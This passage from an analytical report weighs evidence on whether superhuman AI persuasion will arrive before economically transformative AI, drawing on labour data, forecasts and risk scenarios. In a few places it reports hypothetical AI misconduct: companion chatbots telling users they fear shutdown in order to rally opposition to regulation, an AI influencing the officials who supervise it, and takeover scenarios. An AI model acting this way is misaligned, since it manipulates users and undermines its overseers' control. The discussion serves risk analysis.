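Interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for them makes almost no difference here, but the test may miss what higher rates did to office hiring. Its measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly captures effects on industries that produce goods.

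Allowing for education makes much more difference. That adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, if AI replaces the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring to a job, or the effect of a separate cause, if graduates are struggling because the pandemic disrupted their studies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range and don't claim that AI caused the decline.

Some of the decline might also have been a return to normal after the pandemic, when exposed occupations did unusually well. But those occupations had lost that advantage by November 2022, and young people's employment in them then fell by roughly another 18 points relative to the least exposed occupations.

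A bigger problem is that national data show a much smaller difference. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 per cent in the ADP data but only 2 per cent in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, an estimate consistent with zero. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The national shortfall is therefore probably well below 19 per cent.

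### Slower hiring

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young, because people are taking longer to find work. A Dallas Fed analysis also rules out layoffs as the main cause of lower youth employment, but attributes the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce, as many graduates do. Someone who has never worked has no previous occupation, so unemployment figures by occupation can miss these people.

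Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared recent graduates in the summer of 2026 with older graduates, to account for anything that hurt graduates of all ages, and with young people without degrees, to account for anything that hurt young people in general. Recent graduates' unemployment had not risen significantly relative to either group, even when they included people who said they wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. Their national survey data are less precise than millions of payroll records, so they could have missed a modest effect.

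At least half of the slowdown in hiring seems to have little to do with exposure to AI. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) breaks down the fall in the job-finding rate since mid-2023 by group of workers. The rate fell most for people with stable work histories in highly exposed occupations, but less exposed workers accounted for roughly half of the total fall.

In November 2026, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported an estimate that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. The Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US made the estimate by extending the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 and comparing it with the actual number of jobs. This method doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed after 2019, and the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring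 boom may have contributed. White-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had reorganised any work around it.

The report's figures on job advertisements are more informative, because they compare industries. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it had barely changed. But these figures can change quickly. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) shows that the gap in advertisements between the most and least AI-exposed occupations narrowed from 40 to 29 per cent between July and September.

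Firms might also respond to AI by paying people less. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) found that real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in the occupations that use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the opposite for young workers, whose employment fell while their base pay kept up. The results conflict less for older workers. In the ADP data, experienced workers kept their jobs, and people who stayed at the same firm got smaller real pay rises if their occupation was more exposed to AI.

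The findings on young workers can also be squared with Yale's. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57 per cent of them worked in exposed occupations in 2022. A shortfall of about a fifth in that group comes to

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.20 ≈ 1 per cent of all jobs.

Even if AI caused the entire shortfall and ADP's firms were typical, the shortfall would be a serious problem for one age group but barely visible in the total.

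### Selling, serving and counselling

If persuasive AI were replacing people who persuade for a living, jobs in sales, fundraising and counselling should be shrinking before others. The limited evidence points to a difference between brief, routine contact with the public and longer relationships. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of fundraisers or counsellors.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues list bank tellers and receptionists among the relatively exposed occupations, and mention customer service as a field where people fear for entry-level jobs. Family therapists, mental-health social workers and sales managers are relatively unexposed, even though they could work remotely. This fits Frey and Osborne's later view that transactional relationships would be replaced first. However, the exposure ratings come from GPT-4, released in 2023, and may understate how well newer models can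 hold a conversation. They also don't measure whether clients would rather talk to a chatbot at any hour than wait to see a counsellor.

There are some signs of weaker demand for marketing and sales workers. Businesses in the New York region wanted fewer marketing professionals, partly because AI had made the work more efficient, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect retail and sales jobs to decline over the next decade, along with office support and transport jobs. Even if sales jobs do decline, that would be weak evidence that AI is persuasive, because an online shop can replace a sales assistant without persuading anyone.

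On this evidence, persuasion-heavy occupations as a group are not shrinking sooner than others. Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks persuasion will resist automation longer than desk work. EconoTimes reports that he estimates about ten people with AI could do much of the analytical work of a council that once had roughly 35 staff, but he considers meetings, testimony and policy persuasion less exposed. AI can beat debaters in text conversations with strangers, but an economic adviser persuades people who already know her and can hold her responsible for bad advice.

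Some evidence suggests that firms adopting AI ask for less social skill. *Generative AI Adoption and Higher Order Skills* (Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studied 8.4 million job advertisements from 596 US public companies between 2021 and 2024. It compared types of role whose advertisements began to mention tools such as ChatGPT with other roles in the same occupation. After ChatGPT's release, social skills as a share of all skills listed fell by 4.5 per cent in the first group relative to the second. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, which makes it more likely that AI contributed to the change.

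The fall is small in absolute terms, at 0.144 percentage points from an average of about 3.2 per cent. If each advertisement listed 20 skills, that would mean one fewer social skill in roughly every 35 advertisements. Gulati and colleagues tested ten categories of skill, and the result has borderline statistical significance after correcting for that. More than half of the advertisements that mentioned AI tools were for computing and mathematical jobs.

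The missing skills don't seem to be mainly about persuading customers either, since customer service was a separate category and demand for it did not change detectably. Gulati and colleagues interpret the result as a move away from collaboration, perhaps because AI lets work be divided into more self-contained pieces. Collaboration is closer than persuasion to what Deming meant by social skill. For example, a programmer who asks a chatbot about unfamiliar code interrupts colleagues less often, and the chatbot needs to know about code rather than be persuasive.

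### Why statistics lag behind capability

A model can pass a test on the day it is released, but an employer still has to connect it to company records, decide who checks its work and retrain staff. Soto and colleagues treat this work as a fixed cost that is often large and hard to observe. The gains from electricity were slow to arrive for the same reason.

Tasks that AI can't do also limit the gains from tasks it can. Suppose an insurance claim takes 20 days to settle, including one day spent writing letters. If AI halves the writing time, an experiment that timed only the letters would show productivity doubling. But the claim would be settled only half a day, or 2.5 per cent, sooner, because the other steps, such as waiting for a roof inspection, would take as long as before.

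Some gains are also hard to measure. Statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so if a law firm uses AI to do the same work and charges less for it, its measured output may fall. Part of the benefit may show up in the industries that buy AI-assisted services rather than in those that use AI.

The figures are also published late and then revised. In February 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its first estimate of US job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The difference is about 0.25% of all US jobs. If output stayed the same, the revision alone would raise estimated growth in output per worker by about 0.25 percentage points, more than half of the AI effect in the earlier example.

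AI models keep improving while economists analyze their data and prepare to publish. Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026 and published it in November. If METR's time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they grew by a factor of about 2.6 in those five months.

### How far the economy is from transformation

A reasonable threshold for an industrial revolution in a rich country is growth of 10 per cent a year for several years, though there is no agreed figure. Poorer countries have grown that fast by adopting existing technology, but no country at the technological frontier has sustained it in peacetime. At 10 per cent, output doubles in about seven years, compared with 28 years at the recent US rate of 2.5 per cent. Even if AI were responsible for all current US growth, that growth would be only a quarter of the threshold rate.

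The formula for free tasks, 1 / (1 − *s*)², gives a sense of how much automation this would take. For output to rise by 10 per cent in a year through automation alone,

*s* = 1 − 1/√1.10 ≈ 0.047,

so AI would have to take over tasks worth nearly 5 per cent of all spending in that year, and do them for free. It would then have to take over a similar share of the remaining work every following year. Most firms haven't yet used AI intensively even once.

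Employment is also far from the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The estimated shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs is 4.5 per cent of the 33.4 million expected. Many of the people who would have filled those jobs presumably work elsewhere, since the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023.

Productivity should start to grow noticeably faster in sectors exposed to AI than in others well before either threshold is reached. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for that, for a lasting change in employment among exposed groups, and for evidence that investment in AI is making firms more productive. Employment among exposed young workers may already show such a change, but the other two signs had not appeared by mid-2026.

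## Forecasts of the order and how they have fared

Very few people have predicted which capability would come first, and those who did compared persuasion with different milestones. Altman compared it with general intelligence, Barnes compared it with long-term planning, and in the best-known scenario it comes after the automation of programming. A prediction can therefore come true without settling whether persuasive AI arrives before AI transforms the economy.

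### Altman's prediction

Altman predicted in a post on 25 October 2023 that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might "lead to some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post.

So far he is right about the order. AI has out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations, while the best models still fall short of what Epoch AI expects from an ordinary employee. But he didn't say how long a lead would count as "well before", and the lead is still short. The result on debaters came out in June 2026, so if AI became superhuman at general intelligence in early 2028, persuasion would have led by less than two years.

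He also didn't say what kind of persuasion he meant. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the results on debaters and canvassers definitive for text, and adds that people can match the AI if experimenters artificially constrain it. The constraint limited the AI to roughly human typing speed. "Superhuman" fairly describes AI persuasion in ordinary text chat, but nobody has shown that it applies to speech.

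In the interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Cowen, 2025), Altman was more worried about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover. Contests between AI and debaters can't measure accidental influence, because every AI in them is told to persuade.

Even if Altman is completely right, either persuasive AI or economically transformative AI could come first. AI could do most paid work without superhuman general intelligence, and it could do so before it matched professionals at persuading people in person or by phone.

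### Barnes's three tests

Barnes made the most precise forecast. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, she estimated the chance that each of her three persuasive systems would become feasible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. She counted a system as feasible if about $100 million of effort, on top of ordinary progress in machine learning, would be enough to build it. Her estimates were 30 per cent for the companion, 30 per cent for the assistant, and 15 per cent for the AI that people come to trust above all their other sources.

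These numbers are lower than her arguments might suggest. The other 70 per cent for the companion includes a lead of less than a year, planning arriving first, and the companion never working at all. If the three outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 58 per cent.

But they depend on much of the same technology, so on her numbers the chance is probably closer to 30 per cent than 58. Barnes made a case for persuasion coming first, but she didn't think a lead of a year or more was the most likely outcome for any of the three.

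Each system has to work on about half of its users.

| System | Chance given in 2021 | What has to happen | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 30% | After some months, people have a bond with it, and it affects their opinions like "a partner who's fairly charismatic and opinionated" | Partly met |
| Assistant | 30% | People expect it to be "more knowledgeable/reliable than their human friends" and let it filter their information | Partly met |
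| Highly persuasive AI | 15% | Despite a warning that it may lie, people "trust this AI more than other sources of information" for at least a few days | Unmeasured |

There is good evidence that some people form bonds with chatbots, but not that half would bond with the companion Barnes imagined. The surveys don't settle this, because her companion has a persona made for one particular person, while most people who use AI for company use a general assistant. Her test also requires the developer to control which opinions the companion conveys. This is feasible, since the assistant in the eight-week experiment argued against users' views on basic income as instructed. No one has compared a companion's influence with a partner's.

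Barnes's forecast that people would trust an AI assistant more than a knowledgeable friend is the closest to coming true. In Enock and Margetts's British survey, well over half of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat about health, the law and elections. That doesn't mean they trusted chatbots more than a knowledgeable friend, and on relationships they trusted their friends and family far more. Barnes also expected users to become locked in to one product, and the protests over GPT-4o suggest that some did.

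Nobody seems to have tried the test for the highly persuasive AI, in which a charismatic video avatar would talk with people for as long as they wanted and could show them fabricated evidence. The experiments with debaters used typed conversations of about 15 minutes and measured opinions on a policy rather than trust in the persuader.

AI hasn't met the standard for planning either. Barnes had in mind most of a chief executive's job, and AI's time horizon is still measured in hours. If the assistant was feasible by the end of 2026, Barnes's event will happen unless AI can plan at that level before the end of 2027. People may well disagree about the starting date, because no one recorded when an assistant first met her description.

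A single outcome can't show that 30 per cent was the wrong number, but it does allow a score. The usual one is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose the companion and the assistant both arrive in time and the highly persuasive AI doesn't. Barnes's average would be

(0.7² + 0.7² + 0.15²) / 3 ≈ 0.33,

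compared with 0.25 for somebody who answered 50 per cent to everything. If none of them arrives in time, her average would be about 0.07. So an early victory for persuasion would count slightly against the forecaster who argued for it.

### Acting against one's own interest

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, particularly teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. They extend the prediction to persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The size of AI's advantage, the people it is compared with, and the kind of persuasion all matter for scoring this prediction.

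The 2026 experiments don't settle the question, because neither changing an opinion on rail policy nor giving away part of a £1 bonus clearly goes against a person's interest. The debaters and canvassers also worked alone. Since the AI's main advantage was the number of claims it could supply, a team with a searchable file of prepared facts might have matched it.

It is also unclear whether the tie between the debaters and the slowed-down AI supports Narayanan and Kapoor. It does, at least for opinions, if slow typing is one of the minor human limitations they would allow for.

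Their reasoning has held up less well than their prediction. They assumed that speed rarely matters and that people are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. In text conversations, speed mattered a great deal, and even the best coached debater was much less persuasive than the AI. People could still be close to the limit when the stakes are higher.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have replied to the 2026 experiments. A modest test of their prediction would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could pay participants for each correct quiz answer and have persuaders argue for wrong ones, so that anyone they convinced would lose money. An AI would compete against teams of trained salespeople, who could use any simple tools they wanted. The losses would have to be small, so a win for the AI would still be weak evidence that it would also win when people's life savings were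 at stake.

The forum post *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do* reverses Altman's order. It guesses, on evolutionary grounds, that superhuman mathematics and programming will arrive long before superhuman persuasion, though its author suspects this is wrong. The guess was wrong for text, at least, because the win over champion debaters came first.

### Scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed, best-guess story about how AI might develop. It gives dates for advances in both work and social influence. The later rows of the table come from the ending in which companies keep racing.

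| Date in the story | Work | Attachment and influence |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs, and junior programmers struggle to find work | |
| March 2027 | AI is better than the best programmers at coding for AI research | |
| July 2027 | A cheap AI remote worker goes on sale | 10% of Americans consider an AI "a close friend" |
| November 2027 | | AI is better at office politics than any group of people |
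| Mid-2028 | AI begins to transform the economy | Officials almost always accept the AI's recommendations |

In this story, superhuman persuasion comes well after superhuman programming and about half a year before economic transformation. It arrives at nearly the same time as superintelligence, because the AI becomes good at politics by becoming better at everything. Altman, by contrast, expected superhuman persuasion to come well before superhuman general intelligence.

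If beating debaters in text counts as superhuman persuasion, events have already departed from this order. But AI 2027 describes a much harder task, influencing officials who use the AI every day and have a duty to supervise it. It also does not claim that AI could talk anybody into anything. According to AI 2027, the plot would work even if the AI were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, so very little of the story depends on when superhuman persuasion arrives.

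The forecast about friendship looks plausible. In the Elon University survey, 27 per cent of adult internet users had used AI in a personal way, and 31 per cent of those, or about 8 per cent of the total, called their AI a friend. "Close friend" is a higher standard, and Pew's figure of 4 per cent for companionship suggests that fewer people would describe their AI that way.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors now publish updates through the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he founded. Their main milestone is the "automated coder", which AI reaches when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In its next update, the group estimated that progress had been about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in the scenario. It calculated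 that at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

One of the three forecasters was more cautious and gave a 60 per cent chance by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. All three assume that only technical difficulty slows AI down. The group checks the scenario against measures such as how much AI speeds up research and how much public attention AI gets, but not against any measure of persuasion. Its updates therefore provide evidence about how fast one industry is automating, but not about whether persuasive AI or economically transformative AI will come first.

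An older scenario is more useful because most of its dates have passed. Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like", written in August 2021, predicted a flood of AI propaganda from 2024, censorship by AI, and political groups retreating into separate online worlds. It also predicted that AI would not have raised GDP growth by 2026. In effect, it predicted that AI would change politics before it changed the economy.

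Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo, who said he had "basically missed" on propaganda, which had grown less than he feared. He had also expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots, and he now puts the number in the billions. Chatbots have so far had much less visible effect on politics than he predicted, even though more people use them.

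He remains very unsure about the effect on politics. He said it could be as large as he predicted without anybody noticing, or it could be negligible. The people who run bot networks would know more, but they don't publish their results. A company that wanted to shift its users' opinions would also have to measure whether it was succeeding, which he considers a substantial technical problem.

His forecast about GDP was right if it meant only the gains from using AI, which are still hard to find in the statistics, but wrong if it included investment, because building data centres added to US growth. His forecast as a whole is the best available test of whether AI would transform politics before the economy, and by 2026 AI had not visibly transformed either.

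### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled amateur forecasters, runs the most relevant panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports the views of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The median expert expected AI to assist in 18 per cent of US work hours by 2030 and to provide daily companionship for 15 per cent of adults. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) puts the starting points at about 4 per cent of work hours in November 2024 and 6 per cent of adults in 2025, and gives a companionship forecast of 30 per cent of adults by 2040.

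These forecasts imply that AI's share of work hours will grow by roughly 28 per cent a year, compared with about 20 per cent for companionship, so the panel expected help with work to spread faster. But neither number measures AI's ability to persuade people or transform the economy. An hour in which someone uses a chatbot to tidy an email counts as assisted, though AI has automated almost none of it. People can also use an AI companion every day without changing their minds about anything.

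It is too early to score either forecast, and the result of the companionship forecast will depend on which wording is used. Tetlock and Karger describe daily companionship, whereas Wladawsky-Berger's summary mentions only people who report using AI for companionship. The panel's starting figure of 6 per cent lies between Pew's figures for companionship and for emotional support, so whether it was too high or too low depends on which Pew figure is used.

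The experts seem to have been too cautious about mathematics. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical questions. OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems in September 2026.

Other surveys also concentrate on work and research. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey designed around the automation of AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round of questions on artificial general intelligence and METR's time horizons. No panel seems to have been asked whether persuasive AI or economically transformative AI would come first.

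Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual economic growth of only 2.5 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent in standard medium-term forecasts.

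Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI would improve. An impressive demonstration of AI persuasion might change someone's view of how fast AI is improving, but it would not affect most of this disagreement.

### How little persuasion reveals about automation

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let *A* be the claim that AI will do most paid tasks by the end of 2031, and let *E* be the observation that AI out-persuades human experts in text. Suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent belief in *A*. They think *E* would be 90 per cent likely if *A* were true and 80 per cent likely if it were false. After observing *E*, their belief in *A* should be

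(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53 per cent.

The belief hardly changes because *E* was likely either way. These likelihoods are illustrative, but there is reason to think they should be close together, because persuading strangers by text mostly takes fluent writing and a large stock of facts, and a language model could have both while being unable to work unsupervised for a week. Someone who thinks the two abilities are more closely linked might say that *E* would be only 50 per cent likely if *A* were false, in which case their belief would rise to 64 per cent.

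Failure would have been more informative. On the original numbers, if AI had kept losing to human persuaders, the belief in *A* should have fallen to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 33 per cent.

Direct evidence about work is also better. Suppose the automation rate on freelance projects reached 60 per cent next year. If the chance of that happening were 60 per cent with *A* true and 15 per cent with *A* false, belief in *A* should rise from 50 to 80 per cent.

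The same problem affects predictions of dates. The date of automation is the date of persuasive AI plus the gap between them, so learning when persuasive AI arrived helps little if the gap is unknown. Suppose a forecaster's estimates have a standard deviation of two years for the persuasion date and eight for the gap, with independent errors. The standard deviation for the automation date is then √(2² + 8²) ≈ 8.2 years, and it falls only to 8 once persuasive AI arrives. Even a long gap would help forecasters if they knew its length, but economies don't automate repeatedly, so there is no record from which to estimate it.

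### Two opposite mistakes

If persuasive AI arrived long before economically transformative AI, people would talk every day to software that sounded brilliant while the economy changed little. Some people would misjudge AI by relying too much on either these conversations or economic statistics.

Narayanan and Kapoor recount that researchers expected a machine that passed the Turing test to be able to automate many complex tasks, and that language models have fallen well short of this. People naturally make a similar assumption about a machine that talks like a lawyer, expecting it to do a lawyer's job because people who can do the first can usually do the second. A manager who made this mistake might dismiss staff too early, and a forecaster might predict mass unemployment within a year.

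It would be the opposite mistake to conclude from unremarkable growth and employment figures that AI is mostly hype. An observer who had judged electricity that way would have dismissed it for decades. But such figures are still some evidence. If they were 70 per cent likely at this stage when *A* is true and 90 per cent likely when it is false, they would reduce a 50 per cent belief in *A* to about 44 per cent.

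Someone who took account of both observations, and treated them as independent, would multiply the two ratios:

(0.9 / 0.8) × (0.7 / 0.9) ≈ 0.88,

which corresponds to a belief of about 47 per cent. The most visible facts about AI in late 2026 should therefore leave this person almost where they started.

A long gap could also damage the credibility of people who give warnings. If forecasters treated persuasive chatbots as a sign of imminent upheaval and none came for ten years, people would have a reason to ignore later warnings. AI 2027 includes a version of this, in which the public dismisses warnings about a dangerous AI partly because earlier fears of mass disinformation had not come true. Forecasters could avoid some of this damage by making separate predictions about persuasion and automation.

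### Two questions that would settle the order

Forecasting questions need clear outcomes, which are easiest to get by asking about something narrow. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "human-machine intelligence parity", which defines parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave parity a 95 per cent chance by 2040, but the answer would be weak evidence of whether AI could replace professionals.

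The expert panel's question about work hours is a better model. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030* reproduces its wording, which names a St. Louis Fed study as the source. If that study is no longer available, a panel of experts can choose a similar one.

To settle the order, two questions should use the same kind of date and equally broad standards. They could read as follows:

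> **Persuasion.** When will researchers first publish preregistered, randomised experiments in which AI persuades at least as well as the median working professional in six out of ten persuasive jobs? An independent panel draws the ten jobs at random, weighted by total US wages, from occupations for which the O\*NET database rates persuasion as important. The AI speaks wherever the professional would. Researchers judge persuasion by what people do over the next 30 days, such as buying, voting or taking a medicine. The AI must cost no more than the professional.

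> **Automation.** When will researchers first publish a preregistered comparison in which AI does at least 600 of 1,000 paid tasks as well as the median working professional? The same panel draws the tasks at random from all occupations, including physical ones, weighted by total US wages. Judges don't know whether a person or an AI did the work. The AI must cost no more than the professional, including the cost of failed attempts and the time people spend checking.

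The two dates would show which capability came first and by how long. Both tests would need funding every year, because otherwise the order might only reflect which test was funded first. Including physical work in the automation question makes persuasion more likely to come first, since robots may lag behind software, so it would be worth also asking about remote work alone.

A panel should also ask directly how likely persuasion is to come first, because separate forecasts of the two dates aren't enough to work this out. Suppose an expert expects persuasion in 2029, give or take three years, and automation in 2033, give or take six. If the errors follow bell curves and are independent, the chance that persuasion comes first is about 72 per cent. If the same surprises would speed up or delay both, the chance could be as high as 91 per cent.

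## What a long gap would mean for manipulation

If persuasive AI arrives well before economically transformative AI, governments, companies and campaigners will have years to use it on people whose jobs and institutions have otherwise changed little. Those people will also have years to get used to it. A long gap could therefore make manipulation worse or make society better at resisting it.

### Three orders of arrival

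| Order | Who has the persuasive systems | How long people face them | Time to build defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion leads by ten years | AI companies at first, then campaigns, governments and fraudsters | Several elections and most of a childhood | Years, with mistakes to learn from |
| Both arrive within about a year | A few AI companies, perhaps with their governments | Months before AI also does much of the work | Almost none, unless AI helps build them |
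| Automation leads by ten years | Almost anyone, but only at the level of a competent person | Years of ordinary persuasion before anything stronger | Years, but during an economic upheaval |

During a ten-year lead, the companies that first built highly persuasive AI probably couldn't stop others from getting it too. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) concludes from earlier research that architecture and training method matter more than a model's size, which makes persuasive systems accessible to more people. After some training in persuasion, a small open model was already roughly as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. A political party or a fraud ring could run such a model on its own computers, and no company could withdraw it.

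If both capabilities arrived together, the companies with the best persuaders would also have the best automated workers, and they might need to influence only a few people. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, counts changing what people expect of one another as persuasion, such as making each general believe that the others all support a coup. A commenter on the forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* doubts that AI advisers would talk leaders into catastrophes that human advisers wouldn't, but worries more that events will move too fast for leaders to follow and that leaders will have to defer to AI advisers.

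Linch, who writes for Forethought, now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to come before fully automated AI research, because of recent evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. If Linch is right, a ten-year lead for persuasion has also become less likely.

### Why a long lead could be dangerous

Writing propaganda used to take many people. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes cites an estimate that Chinese party workers write about 500 million social media posts, or 0.5 per cent of the country's total. At 50 words each, those posts come to 25 billion words. A model that wrote 750,000 words for a dollar (an assumed price) could produce them all for about $33,000. Propagandists would still need to reach readers, and most of the influence campaigns that OpenAI has caught reached very few.

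Censorship doesn't have that problem, because a censor doesn't need anybody's attention. Its main cost is paying people to read what others write. If AI let one censor do the work of a hundred, a government could afford to check small forums and private groups that it now ignores. Cheaper censorship may therefore be a bigger danger than cheaper propaganda, even though nearly all the experiments are about persuasion.

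Kokotajlo worried mainly about ideologies. He expected their followers to use persuasion tools on themselves as well as on outsiders, which would make an ideology better at spreading and harder to leave. The balance between ideologies might not change if they all had equally good tools, but he thought unequal access would leave fewer, more powerful ones. After a reader's comment, he accepted that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave.

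A simple model shows why keeping members matters. Suppose that each year 1 per cent of outsiders join a movement and 4 per cent of its members leave. The movement's share of the population, *x*, settles where the two flows are equal:

0.01 × (1 − *x*) = 0.04 × *x*, so *x* = 20 per cent.

If a chatbot patiently answered members' doubts and so halved the rate at which they left, the movement would eventually settle at 33 per cent. But it would reach only about 22 per cent after five years and 26 per cent after twenty, so the full effect would appear only if the gap were very long. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured whether chatbots keep people in a movement.

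Barnes expected people to become dependent on assistants because they were useful, and to let the assistants choose their news. She imagined companies using popular companion chatbots to fight regulation, with the chatbots telling users that they feared being modified or shut down. The protests over GPT-4o suggest that some users would support such a campaign.

A company can also misuse its chatbot more directly. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount, xAI's Grok started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The change was too clumsy to go unnoticed, but a subtler one could reach just as many people.

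All of this could affect how people handle later, more powerful AI. Kokotajlo argued that a society that reasons badly will be slower to notice and solve AI safety problems. Poor public reasoning would bring forward the date when it becomes too late to prevent an AI takeover. He wrote that this is the date that matters, and that it could be well before the takeover itself.

Neither Kokotajlo nor Barnes considered persuasion the greatest danger from AI. Kokotajlo expected "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one", meaning that people would become somewhat worse at working out what is true together. He gave a 5 per cent chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Barnes estimated that persuasion, treated as a separate problem, was perhaps a tenth as great a threat as standard alignment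 failure. She also suggested that about a quarter of catastrophes from misaligned AI would involve society-wide persuasion, so it may matter more as part of those catastrophes than on its own.

### How far opinion might move

An argument has to reach people before it can persuade them. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate "receiving" a message from "accepting" it. A rough formula for the effect on a whole population is

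net shift = reach × effect × share retained × share not cancelled by opponents.

As an illustration, suppose persuasive AI reaches 10 per cent of people and moves them by 10 points on a 100-point attitude scale. They retain 40 per cent of the change, and opponents cancel half of what is left:

0.10 × 10 pp × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.2 pp.

If it reaches 60 per cent of people instead, the shift is 1.2 pp.

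The effect and the share retained come from experiments in which paid volunteers shifted their views by about 10 points and kept roughly 40 per cent of that change a month later. The other two inputs are guesses, because reach depends on the product and the topic, and nobody has measured how much rival AIs cancel out each other's effects. The table shows how the answer changes with different inputs.

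| Situation | Reach | Effect (pp) | Retained | Not cancelled | Net shift (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration with low reach | 10% | 10 | 40% | 50% | 0.2 |
| Illustration with high reach | 60% | 10 | 40% | 50% | 1.2 |
| High reach, five to ten months later | 60% | 10 | 14% | 50% | 0.4 |
| High reach, but only passing mentions | 60% | 2.4 | 40% | 50% | 0.3 |
| Campaign chatbot texting voters | 1.7% | 10 | 40% | 50% | 0.03 |

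The fourth row uses the experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which the covert assistant mentioned basic income to 60 per cent of its users. Those who heard its arguments moved by about 2.4 points out of 100, so combining that reach with the effect of a full conversation would be a mistake. The last row uses Tadepalli's report that only 1.7 per cent of the voters targeted by one campaign's chatbots in the 2026 US midterm elections replied.

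Ten points is also too high for a well-known candidate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment in which Kamala Harris's supporters moved almost four points towards Donald Trump after talking to a chatbot that favoured him. Trump's supporters moved about 2.3 points the other way. The chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote.

A longer gap would allow more conversations, but repetition adds little if the effects fade. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, each worth 10 points, and keeps 40 per cent of the accumulated change from month to month. The total approaches

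10 + 4 + 1.6 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points.

The effect reaches 15.6 after the third conversation, so ten years of these conversations would have hardly more effect than one summer of them. The weekly surveys by Velez and colleagues also showed no clear growth in the effect over time, though their participants heard the argument only once or twice on average.

The length of the gap would matter more for effects that don't fade, such as new laws or membership of a movement. A longer gap would also let persuaders reach more people. Velez and colleagues estimate that without the prompts they added late in the experiment, their assistant would have needed 11 more weeks to reach as many users. The formula is much less useful for a small, powerful audience. An AI that advises a cabinet reaches all of it every day, and one changed decision could matter more than a small shift in national opinion.

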